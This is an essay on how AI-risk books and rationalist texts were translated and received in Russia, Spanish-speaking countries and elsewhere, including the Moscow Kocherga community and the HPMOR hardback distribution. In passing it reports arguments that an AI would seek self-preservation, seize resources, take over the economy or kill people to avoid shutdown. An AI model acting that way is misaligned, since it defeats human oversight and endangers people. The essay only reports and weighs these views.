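The Lifeboat page has no date, but Turchin had probably finished the translations by about 2008. He joined the transhumanist movement in 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's speaker profile, *Alexei Turchin*. The page describes his own Russian book on human extinction as still in progress, and Bostrom contributed a foreword to that book in 2008. Bostrom's institute in Oxford lists the foreword as *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (Bostrom, 2008). The odd title looks like a mistranslation of *вводное слово*, which can mean either a parenthetical word or introductory remarks.

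Bostrom's *Угрозы существованию человечества* ("Threats to the Existence of Humanity") also appears in translation on a Russian website about synergetics, the study of self-organising systems. It is filed under philosophy, with the notes translated and more than 100 references kept. When a phrase was hard to translate, Turchin sometimes put the English in brackets after the Russian so that readers could check his choice.

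Turchin later wrote for English-language readers as well. In *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019* (Turchin, 2019), he said that Russia was prone to technological catastrophes because it combined advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk.

### Volunteers take on the Sequences

By May 2012, a Russian site, lesswrong.ru, hosted translations from the Sequences. *We Don't Drink Vodka (LW Moscow report)*, written by the organiser of the early Moscow meetings, describes the group's first meeting that month, when five people met at a Subway restaurant to discuss the site and make plans. The most recent meeting before the report drew 17.

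*Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (Matyukhin, 2018) gives the fullest account of what followed. By 2018, volunteers had put a few hundred translated posts on lesswrong.ru, from the Sequences and other sources such as Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. Matyukhin does not say how many were from the Sequences or name the translators. The site had about 800 unique visitors a day, which implies at least 290,000 page views a year. The Portuguese volunteers' site, with almost 400 posts, had about 25,000.

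The choice of texts may explain part of the difference. The Portuguese team preferred short introductions, whereas the Sequences are a long course in reasoning that people can follow for months. Russian readers also had Harry Potter fan fiction to introduce them to the Sequences.

*Native Russian speakers wanted (for proofreading LW texts, again)* repeats an appeal for people willing to spend an hour or two reading one translated sequence. Its writer, who had an email address at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, did not name the text but promised to reveal it later, presumably so that readers would approach the Russian without preconceptions. This is a good way to find out whether a translation reads well, but a poor way to catch mistranslations that read smoothly.

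A Moscow reading club read the translations together. In its notes, *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong"), members wrote down what they would now do differently, what they still did not understand and what they disagreed with. They had summaries of the first two volumes of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, and by August 2020 they were reading Scott Alexander on the value of civility. The notes are better evidence of reading than page views, but they cover only one club and mostly texts about reasoning.

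### The basement in Moscow

The club met at Kocherga, a venue that Matyukhin and a friend opened in September 2015. It is named after the fireplace poker ("kocherga" in Russian) that Ludwig Wittgenstein supposedly brandished at Karl Popper. One of the founders told HSE, a Moscow university, that the local LessWrong group had been meeting wherever it could, and described Kocherga as a place for nerds to work on their own strange things.

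It was an "anticafe", a common type of business in Russia that charges for time and provides free tea and biscuits. Visitors paid 2.5 roubles a minute to sit in four semi-basement rooms. It held 40 to 50 public events a month. In a typical week, a visitor could practise imagining why a plan would fail on Monday, discuss the Sequences on Friday and attend the regular LessWrong meeting on Sunday. Matyukhin refused to add poetry evenings or yoga, which would have brought in more visitors, because he wanted to attract people with unusual interests.

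His retrospective gives these figures for the summer of 2018:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Followers on VK, a Russian social network | 13,000 |
| Registered members of the national chat | more than 1,500 |
| Members active in the chat each week | 150 |
| Members posting in the chat each week | 50 |
| Different people visiting Kocherga each month | at least 150 |
| People trained in paid courses over three years | more than 150 |

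The visitor figure leaves out guests without a club card but includes people who only wanted a desk. Even with that uncertainty, a few hundred active people is a lot for a movement that began in a sandwich shop. But most of them had come for rationality, and the two-day workshops taught planning, habits and probability without necessarily covering arguments about superintelligence.

The attempt to build an EA group went less well. In 2016 five or six people formed a team and translated parts of the *EA Handbook*, a collection of introductory texts. They stopped partly because of arguments against translation like those Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours later published. The members also wanted different things. Those who thought only AI safety mattered mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or somewhere similar. Others preferred local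 causes. Taking a well-paid job and donating the salary had little appeal in a country where salaries were much lower than in America.

Money was a problem throughout. Kocherga cost about $8,700 a month to run and brought in $6,000 to $9,000, and Matyukhin covered most of the losses with proceeds from his Yandex stock options. In early 2019 Matyukhin reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that funds local groups, had turned down one application and invited another. He did not reapply in the next round, partly because Kocherga might have competed with a separate EA Russia team for the same budget.

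### What scientists and journalists made of the warnings

Vladimir Smolin, a researcher at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, wrote the most thorough Russian review of one of the books, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The review, *Перспективы человека в эпоху технологической сингулярности* (Smolin, 2020) ("The Prospects of Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity"), appeared in a philosophy of science journal a year after the Russian edition came out. Smolin classed the book as popular science and science fiction, meant more to interest readers than to report research, and thought it succeeded brilliantly at interesting them.

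Smolin was more critical of the definitions. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals, and also says that lifeless matter has goals, such as reaching a state of minimum energy. Smolin points out that a galaxy settling into such a state has done something complex, so by this definition it should be intelligent. He also objects to defining consciousness as subjective experience, because this equates one unknown with another, as in *x* = *y*.

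He also noticed three convenient assumptions in the opening story, in which a secret team builds an AI and takes over the world economy: a single company has enough computing power, the internet contains enough information to train the system, and the first version works so well that nobody has to debug it under supervision. Because the story needs all three, it is less likely than it feels to someone reading it.

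Smolin reports the main warning, the instrumental convergence thesis, without disputing it. Tegmark expects an AI to try to preserve itself and seize resources, and also to develop curiosity, which could change its original goal. Smolin ends by calling for the strictest control over an AI's ability to improve itself. He also thought Tegmark's forecasts were out of date in one respect. Tegmark had written that practically nobody expected human-level AI within a few years, but by 2020, according to Smolin, many researchers expected it between 2025 and 2035.

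Smolin wished Tegmark had spent less time on colonising galaxies. The book assumes, for illustration, a one in a thousand chance each year of a nuclear war that destroys both sides. The chance of getting through 10,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. Smolin concludes that we should ask how to survive the next 1,000, 100 and especially ten years. That priority is sensible, but at that rate the risk over ten years is only about 1%, so the case for emphasising the next decade has to rest on AI itself.

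Other scholars took the danger seriously but sought different remedies. In *Artificial intelligence in society* (Semenov, 2023), Alexei Semenov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reviewed public statements of concern about AI and identified cultural and historical factors that could counteract catastrophe. He also considered how to preserve genuine knowledge among professionals and spread it to the public. Preserving and spreading knowledge would help against a flood of AI-generated falsehoods, but much less against an AI that had escaped control.

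An essay from the Russian International Affairs Council's *Artificial Intelligence* is much more welcoming of strong AI, which it presents as a step in evolution comparable to the formation of cells from molecules. It argues that this step is inevitable unless humanity perishes first, and that it will eventually rescue us, because only non-biological life can outlast the solar system and preserve our civilisation's "information code". The essay cites the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, a different person from the translator. The rescue it describes would save a record of humanity but not the people themselves, and the record would survive only if the machines had a reason to keep it, which Bostrom questions.

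No review of Bostrom's or Russell's books in a Russian national newspaper has come to light. The popular press seems to have noticed the subject mainly after ChatGPT. Lyubov Sokovikova introduced readers of the science site Hi-News to Yudkowsky in *Уничтожит ли нас искусственный интеллект* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Us?") (Sokovikova, 2023). She began by saying that people do not usually discuss extinction by AI seriously, and that nothing proves neural networks can become conscious and remake the world. She then asked why more than 1,000 experts had signed a letter calling for a pause, and discussed Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. She also wrote that the signatories included several winners of a Nobel Prize in computing, which does not exist; she presumably meant the Turing Award. The article presented Yudkowsky's argument,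 but its opening repeats the common mistake of thinking that the argument depends on AI becoming conscious.

### After February 2022

Kocherga closed its rooms during the pandemic and continued online for two years. Matyukhin left the country after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. About six years after the retrospective, he told a reader that the project had been mostly dead since the invasion, and that the team had recently shut down the last chats and archived the website. EA groups in Russian cities also disappeared. Most of their organisers emigrated, and those who stayed kept in touch mainly online.

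Book publishing suffered because some Western publishers and authors stopped selling rights to Russia. The novelist Neil Gaiman, for example, said he would not renew his Russian contracts. This mostly affects new books, since existing licences normally run until they expire. Volunteers could still buy and give away hundreds of Russian copies of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* after the invasion. No rights holder is known to have withdrawn an AI risk book from Russia, and a Russian edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was still planned in 2025.

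Web translation, which needed no shop or foreign licence fee, continued. Open Philanthropy put Russian on its list of 13 languages in August 2022, six months after the invasion, although it was wary of places where translation carried political risks. Mandarin was not on the list. In the comments on *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, a Russian team said it was translating a lot of EA material, including articles by 80,000 Hours, and had tested applicants and hired two translators from the EA and LessWrong community. There is no public count of the Russian articles Open Philanthropy paid for.

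Volunteers also translated into Russian *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (*Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ*), a long introduction to AI dangers by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. According to a note at the start of the translation, readers need almost no knowledge of AI safety to follow it. It could therefore serve as course material for beginners, although no complete Russian version of AGI Safety Fundamentals has been found. Lesswrong.ru's copy leaves the bibliography in English, so readers who want to go further soon need to read English.

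LessWrong.ru was still online in October 2026, and its news feed, *Сборщик RSS-лент* (2026), was passing on new LessWrong posts in English. The feed is automatic, so it doesn't show that anyone was still translating.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book has an official website in Russian, titled *Если кто-то его сделает, все умрут* ("If someone makes it, everyone will die"). Its press kit includes covers and biographies for journalists but leaves the authors' names in Latin letters, which a Russian publisher probably wouldn't do. The site is therefore weak evidence for a printed Russian edition.

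Russians who never look at such sites could still come across the argument in the news. On 28 October 2026 InoSMI, a state-owned service that translates the foreign press, carried a Business Insider article as *Подсчитано: риск гибели человечества из-за ИИ превышает 50%* ("Calculated: Risk of Humanity's Destruction by AI Exceeds 50%"). The figure is Soares's. Any such number is largely a matter of judgement, but "Calculated" makes it sound like the result of a formula. InoSMI probably reaches many people who would never open the Sequences, though it gives them much less of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

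### Who went on to work on AI safety?

Attendance at the Moscow meetings rose from eight or ten in early 2013 to 30 or 40 by the middle of 2014, and Kocherga then replaced a few large meetings with many small ones. The translations helped the community grow by giving people something to discuss, but the group also had free rooms at Yandex for its early meetings and an organiser willing to spend his savings.

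Nobody has counted how many readers of the Russian translations entered AI safety. Matyukhin wrote that people had changed careers and found jobs because of Kocherga, without saying which jobs. He thought it probably increased the number of people who became involved in AI safety or moved to the United States, though he said this was hard to measure. Organisers also say that most Russian effective altruists found the movement through HPMOR and then the Sequences, and that many now work full-time for EA organisations or as independent researchers. These organisers know the community well, but their account is anecdotal, and a job at an EA organisation may have nothing to do with AI.

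The careers that can be traced show how much the categories differ. Berezhnoi, who co-founded EA Russia, moved to New York and runs an online group for people without a local group. Matyukhin has written about Squiggle Hub, a platform for sharing code that makes estimates under uncertainty. Both kept working on things the movement uses, but neither job is alignment research. Turchin did become an existential risk researcher, but he had read the essays in English before he translated them.

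The members of Kocherga who cared most about AI could only start with Russian texts, because the work they wanted was abroad and in English. If one of them had joined MIRI, Moscow would have lost an organiser to AI safety research. After 2022 people had other reasons to leave, so even a list of those who emigrated would not show how many left because of the translations.

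## Did translated Harry Potter fan fiction bring people into AI safety?

Translated Harry Potter fan fiction probably brought some people into AI safety, most of them Russian, but nobody knows how many. Organisers credit HPMOR with introducing most Russian effective altruists to the movement, and Russian fans printed enough copies that some effect should be visible. However, the people who handed out the books tracked where the copies went much more carefully than what happened afterwards.

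Yudkowsky published the story in instalments on FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, making it longer than *War and Peace*. It is free to read online, but publishers need J. K. Rowling's permission to sell it.

### How the story teaches reasoning

In Yudkowsky's version, Harry Potter's aunt marries an Oxford professor, and the couple raise Harry on science. At 11 he learns that magic exists and goes to Hogwarts, the school for wizards. He finds wizards irritatingly backward and inconsistent, and he starts running experiments on magic.

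The story presents its lessons as scenes. Early on, Harry sets his classmate Hermione a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. She must guess his secret rule for sequences of three numbers. He tells her that 2-4-6 obeys the rule, and she may test other sequences before she guesses. She tests only sequences that fit the rule she has in mind, hears "yes" each time, and guesses wrong. The actual rule is that the numbers must increase. To find that out, she needed to try a sequence she expected to fail, such as 1-2-3. Readers who have just made the same mistake are likely to remember the lesson.

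Harry's experiments with Draco Malfoy teach a harder lesson, which is how to change your mind when you have a lot to lose. Draco's family believes that wizards with non-magical parents are inferior, and the results make him doubt it. Because he has so much at stake, the episode teaches this better than a list of biases would.

The plot of HPMOR has hardly anything to do with AI. The closest it comes is near the end, when the villain, Voldemort, has heard prophecies that Harry will endanger the world and forces him to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. Someone who later reads about alignment may recognise the problem of binding a powerful mind in advance. But the book's admirers don't put much weight on such parallels. They think it matters because it makes clever young people want to save the world and then act on that wish.

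Yudkowsky wrote the story partly to promote LessWrong and the skills he taught there, and many chapters directed readers to the relevant posts. Some also asked for donations to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches courses based on his work. He pointed out that a huge number of people already knew the Harry Potter world. The economist James Miller, an acquaintance and donor, called HPMOR an "excellent marketing strategy" in a 2012 book. Yudkowsky was predicting an apocalypse that sounded like pseudoscience, and Miller thought good lessons in rationality could overcome readers' scepticism.

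Miller also called the strategy "profoundly arrogant", because it assumes that people who become more rational will agree with Yudkowsky. This assumption is a weakness, since someone who has learned from the number puzzle to look for evidence against a favourite theory can do the same with a theory of superintelligence.

### Fourteen languages, one large printing

Fans have translated at least part of HPMOR into Chinese, Czech, French, German, Hebrew, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Latvian, Norwegian, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian. Korean is missing from that list. Only the Russian and Hebrew translations are confirmed complete, and the Swedish one seems to stop after ten chapters. The Chinese version has its own fan site, although one writer on China pleaded with the community never to translate the book into Chinese.

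The German translators are unusually well organised for volunteers and, unlike most volunteers who translate essays, they keep revising their text. Their project page, *hpmor de*, describes software that rebuilds the PDFs and e-books whenever someone corrects the text. They also use a spell-checking program, maintain a dictionary for it, and based their e-book scripts on the French project's.

Russian is the only language with a confirmed large print edition. Russian-speaking fans had already printed small batches for themselves when Eksmo, a major publishing house, asked permission to publish the book commercially. Rowling and her agents refused, so only a non-commercial edition was possible.

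### Where 21,000 sets went

Mikhail Samin organised that edition with about 200 helpers. He was a political activist who had led Russia's Pastafarians, a self-described parody religion. In July 2018 he asked the public for 1.086 million roubles, about $17,000, to print 1,000 copies. He raised that amount within 30 hours. By the end of September, 7,278 people had given 11.4 million roubles, about $175,000. That would have covered the costs of Kocherga, the rationalist venue in Moscow, for about 20 months.

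Samin calls the campaign the most funded in the history of Russian crowdfunding, a record it held for about a day before a board game's campaign overtook it. He printed 21,000 sets of three hardback volumes, each about 630 pages long, with a new introduction by Yudkowsky. Opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation helped audit the campaign to show that nobody was making a profit.

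About 11,000 sets went to backers. Samin had promised from the start to give others to libraries and to winners of olympiads, the national and international science competitions for school pupils. He only began sending books to the winners in December 2022. A machine-translated copy of his offer survives on prog.world as *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*. Winners who were still at school or university could fill in a short form and receive the set by courier. To reassure them and presumably their parents, the offer linked to recommendations from a literary critic, a coach of Moscow's mathematics team and the head of a university centre for deep learning.

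Winners in mathematics and computer science could also request a Russian copy of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which the offer described as a book about the alignment problem. Of the first 400 or so winners to receive HPMOR, about 250 also asked for Russell's book. This is some of the better evidence on this question, since it shows that most of them were at least curious about the subject. But the book was free, and some may never have opened it.

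The team had reasons to hurry. A new Russian law banned many mentions of LGBTQ people in books, and nobody was sure whether it would apply to HPMOR. The team could not sell the remaining sets because of copyright, and could not swap them for donations to foreign charities because people in Russia could no longer send money abroad.

Samin (2025) reports in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that about 15,000 sets had gone out by early 2025. They went to the backers, about 1,500 olympiad winners, and libraries that had asked for the book, which got 2,126 copies. That leaves a few hundred for others, mostly students of computer science and machine learning. Delivering a set cost around $5. The campaign money had run out by then, and the team had spent about 2.2 million roubles of its own on postage and on copies of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*. Samin wrote that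 the team still had 6,000 sets and did not know what to do with them.

### From the printing press to two fellows

Under the original plan, a gifted student would read HPMOR, pass it on to friends and pick up some of the values of effective altruism. The student would then receive emails introducing 80,000 Hours' career advice and particular causes, and would join the community. Samin collected the addresses but sent almost none of the emails.

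| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Sets printed | 21,000 | – |
| Sets sent out by early 2025 | about 15,000 | 71% |
| Olympiad winners who received one and can be emailed | 1,500 | 10% |
| Winners emailed about the Atlas Fellowship | "some", all still at school | unknown |
| Winners who became Atlas fellows | "a couple" | unknown |

The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, had links to effective altruism. If "a couple" means two, the project produced one fellow for every 7,500 sets sent out, or one for every 750 olympiad winners. The $175,000 comes to $87,500 per fellow. These figures are almost meaningless as a measure of the book, even though they look terrible.

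Of the 1,500 winners, only those still at school got the email and so had the chance to become fellows. Samin does not say how many that was. Two fellows would be an excellent result if 20 pupils received the email, but a poor one if 500 did. The 11,000 sets that went to backers don't belong in the calculation either, since nobody tried to recruit the backers for anything.

Receiving a fellowship as a teenager also doesn't mean that someone went on to work in AI safety. Some fellows will have gone into other fields, while a winner who read HPMOR, found LessWrong and became a researcher without answering an email would not appear in the table. Such people may exist. In the discussion of Samin's post, one reply mentioned a gold medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics who had recently got in touch and was working through ARENA, a course in technical skills for alignment research.

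There is also no comparison group for the recipients. Every winner had asked for the book, and some had already read it online, so they were more interested than the average medallist before they received it. The two fellows might have applied to Atlas anyway. Allocating the remaining 6,000 sets by lottery and surveying everyone a few years later would mostly measure the effect of owning the book in hardback, because those who missed out could still read the same text free online.

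The table shows how little time anyone had for the follow-up. Samin had none, and said that everyone else in the Russian-speaking EA community was busy. More than 60 of the 1,500 had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. He argued that a Russian-speaking researcher would do more good by sending the most promising of them a summary of the risk and offering to talk than by continuing with most technical alignment research. Spending an hour on each of 60 medallists would take less than two weeks' work, and gaining a single strong researcher would easily justify the time. The weakness in his argument is that he had no estimate of how many would agree to talk.

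In May 2026, Samin posted data on what Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR. Their opinions are useful evidence, but readers can love the book without changing career because of it.

The dates also make it unlikely that the printed edition built the Russian community. The Moscow meetings were already growing fast by 2014, four years before Samin's campaign began. If HPMOR caused that growth, it did so through the free online text. The hardbacks may have reached younger readers since, but by then most of the groups those readers could have joined were closing or had moved online.

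### What people say brought them in

Surveys of LessWrong's users give the only firm percentages. In *2012 Survey Results*, 262 people, or 22.1% of about 1,185 respondents, said that HPMOR had referred them to the site. The book was then unfinished and less than three years old. Another 265 had been there since Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. Links on other blogs accounted for 23.5% and friends for 12.4%. In the 2013 survey, which had 1,636 respondents, the share referred by HPMOR was about a quarter, and many more had read the book.

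This is strong evidence that HPMOR sent people to LessWrong, but weaker evidence that it brought them into AI safety. In the 2012 survey, nearly a fifth of respondents had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and another 8.4% had never heard of them. The survey's author jokingly told this last group that the Sequences were by "the same guy who wrote Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality". Apparently, someone could spend time on LessWrong and know the fan fiction without having come across the essays it was meant to lead to.

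The question about referrals also doesn't cover how respondents found the source they named. One user pointed out that nearly half of them named either Overcoming Bias or HPMOR, and wanted to know what had led them there. A friend who was already a member may have recommended HPMOR, in which case the friend deserves some of the credit.

The shares are also old. Yudkowsky was still adding chapters when people filled in the forms, and each new chapter gave him a chance to send readers to LessWrong. *2022 Survey Results* suggests that people find the site and then leave as they get older. The mean age stayed around 27 for years, and 56% of the 185 people who gave their age in 2022 were under 30. Many of the people HPMOR brought in ten years earlier had probably left by then, and a teenager in 2022 had other ways to hear about AI risk.

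Most importantly for translation, these surveys were in English and ran on an English-language site. A Russian who read HPMOR and the Sequences in Russian and went to meetings in Moscow had little reason to fill one in. No known survey asks people working on AI safety whether a translated HPMOR brought them into the field.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. One reply to Samin's post claimed that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin in AI safety got there because of HPMOR. Turchin is at least one exception, since he was translating Yudkowsky's essays about two years before the first chapter appeared. A larger problem is that the book is popular with the kind of Russian teenager who does well in mathematics and computer science. If half of all olympiad winners had read it, about half of the winners who went into AI safety would have read it even if it had influenced nobody. To show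 an effect, the share of readers would have to be clearly higher among safety researchers than among their former classmates, and nobody has compared the two. Still, enough people say the book changed their plans that it is hard to believe it had no effect at all.

### Is it a good book to send to clever teenagers?

The argument over this question began with a different project. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the managers of an EA fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of HPMOR to winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad and its European counterpart for girls. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final say, did not approve the grant. People have confused Yagudin's project with Samin's ever since, though Samin says his had no connection with the grant.

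Critics of the grant asked why anyone who wanted mathematicians to join effective altruism would give them a book that barely mentions it. They doubted that this was the best use of $28,000 and wanted evidence. A defender replied that membership mattered much less than getting the winners to think clearly about the long-term future. He also argued that mathematics winners could go on to summer programmes such as SPARC, which already took in students like them. This is a decent argument for the grant, but it counts against the Russian distribution, which had no such programme and hardly any emails.

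The olympiads had already selected for ability, so the book only had to interest the winners. Its length is a further worry, because a 660,000-word novel selects for free time and a taste for fantasy at least as much as for research ability, and a busy student might get more from a ten-page article. But a teenager who would never open an article on existential risk may stay up all night reading a fantasy novel.

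Olympiad medallists disagree about this. One wrote under Samin's post that medallists were not an especially useful audience and that HPMOR had no value for future alignment researchers. Another, who had come to AI safety partly through HPMOR ten years earlier, called the plan extremely reasonable. Both were reading a forum for effective altruists, so neither is a typical medallist.

It is also debatable whether a whole field should be introduced through one man's fan fiction. A reader who finds this Harry insufferable, as a TechCrunch writer who called him a "know-it-all" evidently did, may dismiss the fear of AI as just another of Yudkowsky's enthusiasms. The Russian team's parcels offered a good answer by including books by Russell and Ord, neither of whom needs Yudkowsky's reputation to be taken seriously, but unfortunately only some of the winners got those books.

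The harshest criticism came on LessWrong, where a commenter on *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* said that picking out high-value people and drawing them into a community "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin answered that he wanted people who might help with a very important problem to learn about it and be able to work on it if they thought it worth their time. Universities and employers also recruit olympiad winners without being called cults. But Samin had said he wanted to "alignment-pill" the winners, and a student who fills in a form to get a free novel may not expect to end up on a recruitment list. The public offer did say that the book popularised critical thinking and effective altruism, and that the organisers hoped talented readers would do more good as a result.

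In the same discussion, someone suggested leaving the spare sets in hotels and restaurants. Another user replied that the books would stop feeling like a prize if people saw them everywhere. The team preferred to make students earn the books. A volunteer wrote a small hacking puzzle for finalists in the national cybersecurity olympiad who had not won, and gave them to those who solved it.

The translation may have benefits besides recruitment. Samin's team also hoped to reach students at Yandex's school of data analysis, one of the main routes into machine learning in Russia. Most of these students will build ordinary products and never work on alignment, but if some later hold senior jobs and have at least heard why a race to build superintelligence might be dangerous, they could be easier to persuade not to join one. This is a modest hope, and any effect would be even harder to measure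 than the number of fellows.

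## How were the books received in Spanish, French and Korean?

Spanish-language writers wrote a lot about AI and extinction in 2026, but most of them discussed the people issuing the warnings and said little about the books' arguments. The best-known French reply is older and more technical. In Korea, a Go match in March 2016 seems to have made a far deeper impression than any book. No Korean review of Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell has been found, nor has a French one in a national newspaper, so the Spanish evidence is by far the strongest of the three.

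### Praise from readers who disagreed

Destino's press sheet for Yudkowsky and Soares's book carries three endorsements, two of which come with reservations. Marta Peirano, a journalist who writes about technology and power, calls the book very interesting even if you disagree with its conclusion. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI thinks it is wrong to forecast extinction, but he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that advanced AI systems with goals of their own are coming. Only the philosopher Hugo Viciana endorses the worry without reservation. He tells readers who don't understand how an AI works that the engineers who build one don't fully understand it either.

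Another version of the sheet for Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives 4 March 2026 as the publication date, seven weeks earlier, and has no endorsements above the summary, so Destino probably added them while preparing the launch. Quoting people who reject the conclusion was a shrewd way to sell a book with this title, because it shows sceptics that they can read it without joining a movement.

Endorsements are poor evidence of reception, since the publisher chooses the sentence and leaves out the reasons. It is a pity that Destino didn't print Sevilla's reasons, because anyone who expects powerful machines with their own goals but no extinction has to explain what would protect people. Sevilla may have a good answer. Perhaps the goals would be close enough to ours, or the machines would improve slowly enough for engineers to correct them.

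### Diéguez and the elite that controls AI

The fullest Spanish reply came before the translation was out. Antonio Diéguez, a professor of logic and philosophy of science in Málaga, wrote it for the February 2026 issue of Letras Libres, a magazine of ideas with editions in Mexico and Spain. In *El apocalipsis*, Diéguez (2026) gives the book's English title with his own translation, says the title speaks for itself, and moves on to Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir.

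According to Diéguez, the technology magnates say that a superintelligence out of control would destroy humanity, while one aligned with human interests would save humanity by carrying it into a posthuman phase. They conclude that governments must leave them alone, since only they know how to build the aligned kind. He mentions a party in a San Francisco mansion where guests discussed how humanity should end. One guest proposed building a superintelligence that could learn to do good by itself, so that people would at least leave a moral heir. Diéguez asks why we should care whether whatever exists after us shares our idea of goodness.

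He also thinks the forecasts are nearly worthless because nobody knows what will happen, and he gives predictions of doom as little credit as the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technological optimism. He considers Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe this century hocus-pocus. He complains that Bostrom first terrified readers with a supposedly definitive analysis of superintelligence and has since moved towards the optimists in *Deep Utopia* (2024). The first part of this complaint is unfair, given how cautious Bostrom's foreword to *Superintelligence* is.

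At the end, Diéguez asks Gemini, Google's AI, whether the executives are sincere. The reply is that many may really be frightened, but that such talk is also a powerful marketing tool. He agrees and suspects marketing too. A language model's reply mostly reflects how often people have written something, so this one confirms that the suspicion is common but gives no further reason to believe it.

In September he returned to the subject in the same magazine with *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* ("Containing Silicon Valley and Other Difficult Endeavours") (Diéguez, 2026). He argues that the real danger is the elite that controls AI, and that this elite stirs up fear of the apocalypse so that governments will let it act without regulation.

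This is wrong as a description of Yudkowsky and Soares. They compare superintelligence to a global suicide bomb and call for an immediate halt to its development, which is the opposite of asking for a free hand. The February essay discusses them in the same section as Thiel, who suspects that the Antichrist will come to power by promising safety from technology, probably through a world government. The treaty they propose is the sort of thing Thiel fears. Diéguez acknowledges that Yudkowsky is one of the harshest critics of how companies develop AI, but he never considers what that implies for his theory of motives.

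The argument works better if it is about effects. A frightened public might turn to whichever company sounds most responsible, whatever Yudkowsky and Soares intended. But their book leaves very little room for a responsible company, because the "anyone" in its title includes a careful laboratory and a democratic government. Diéguez thinks the outcome depends on who is in charge, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that with present methods it doesn't. This is their main disagreement, and it depends on whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. Diéguez doesn't discuss that question, only whether a machine that understands the world as well as people do is feasible at all.

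His practical demands overlap with those of Yudkowsky and Soares more than he seems to notice. He wants to contain Silicon Valley, which he considers easier and more urgent than containing AI, and he questions why anyone puts so much energy into reaching general AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome any measure that slowed Silicon Valley's companies down, but they would add that containing those companies does nothing about laboratories in other countries.

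### Fonseca and the argument from ignorance

Letras Libres published Diego Fonseca's *Claude, ¿vas a matarnos a todos?* ("Claude, Are You Going to Kill Us All?") two weeks after Diéguez's second article. Fonseca (2026) observes that some people make apocalyptic prophecies while others dismiss them, and argues that the problem is that we know nothing about AI. Kraus (2025), an American reviewer, made a milder version of this point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, a site about law and national security.

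Ignorance is also one of the book's premises, and Viciana chose it for the press sheet. So the two sides agree that we know very little, but disagree about what to do. When nobody knows whether a new drug is safe, regulators make the company show that it is before selling it, rather than treating the optimist and the pessimist as equally wrong and allowing the sale. If that rule is right for AI, Fonseca's premise supports a halt.

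It doesn't support the book's title, though. "Everyone dies" is a confident prediction, and someone who knows nothing is in no position to make it. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps are not. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but knows it will win. That is true of chess because the two players have opposite goals by definition. The book has to establish by other means that a superintelligence would be an opponent at all, and Fonseca can reasonably doubt that it does.

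### September 2026

Much of this writing responded to that month's news. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and posted that the AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. In *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?* ("Are We All Going to Die at the Hands of AI?"), a column for the Argentine news site Cenital, Muro (2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views. Coxon said in an interview that colleagues feared extinction before the end of the decade, because a much more intelligent system might kill people to avoid being switched off.

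Muro replies that every such warning also advertises what the companies can do, because nobody who predicts that a product will end the world questions how powerful it is or whether the share price is justified. This explains why an executive might not mind being called dangerous, but it explains less well why someone who has just given up a job at the company would issue the same warning.

Luis Antonio Espino expresses the same suspicion in *El discurso de la IA* (2026), a piece about Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman subtitled "merchants of the apocalypse". He argues that the three want to be prophets of AI's future to avoid responsibility for what their companies do now. He adds that listening to them doesn't mean blindly accepting what they say.

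Two other contributors to Letras Libres looked beyond the executives:

- Turrent Mena (2026), in *La probabilidad del apocalipsis*, argues that we get used to the dangers we understand and turn those beyond our control, such as AI, into apocalyptic nightmares. He is right about the first half. Traffic kills more than a million people a year and hardly anyone loses sleep over it. But that could equally mean that people fear cars too little.
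- López Blanco (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial*, places the risk in the judgement of the people who design, launch and manage AI, and wants rules for people instead of algorithms. A treaty against building superintelligence would be exactly such a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares would object only to the idea that good judgement could make the machine safe once somebody had built it.

That month, the book section of the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es published *¿Nos va a matar la Inteligencia Artificial?* ("Is Artificial Intelligence Going to Kill Us?"), in which Rey (2026) noted that people had moved from worrying about their jobs to worrying about the species. The list of eight books that followed opened with *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari's history of information networks, rather than with a warning. Next came Karen Hao's account of the rise of OpenAI, which is about who holds the power, a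 subject most of the columnists also wanted to discuss.

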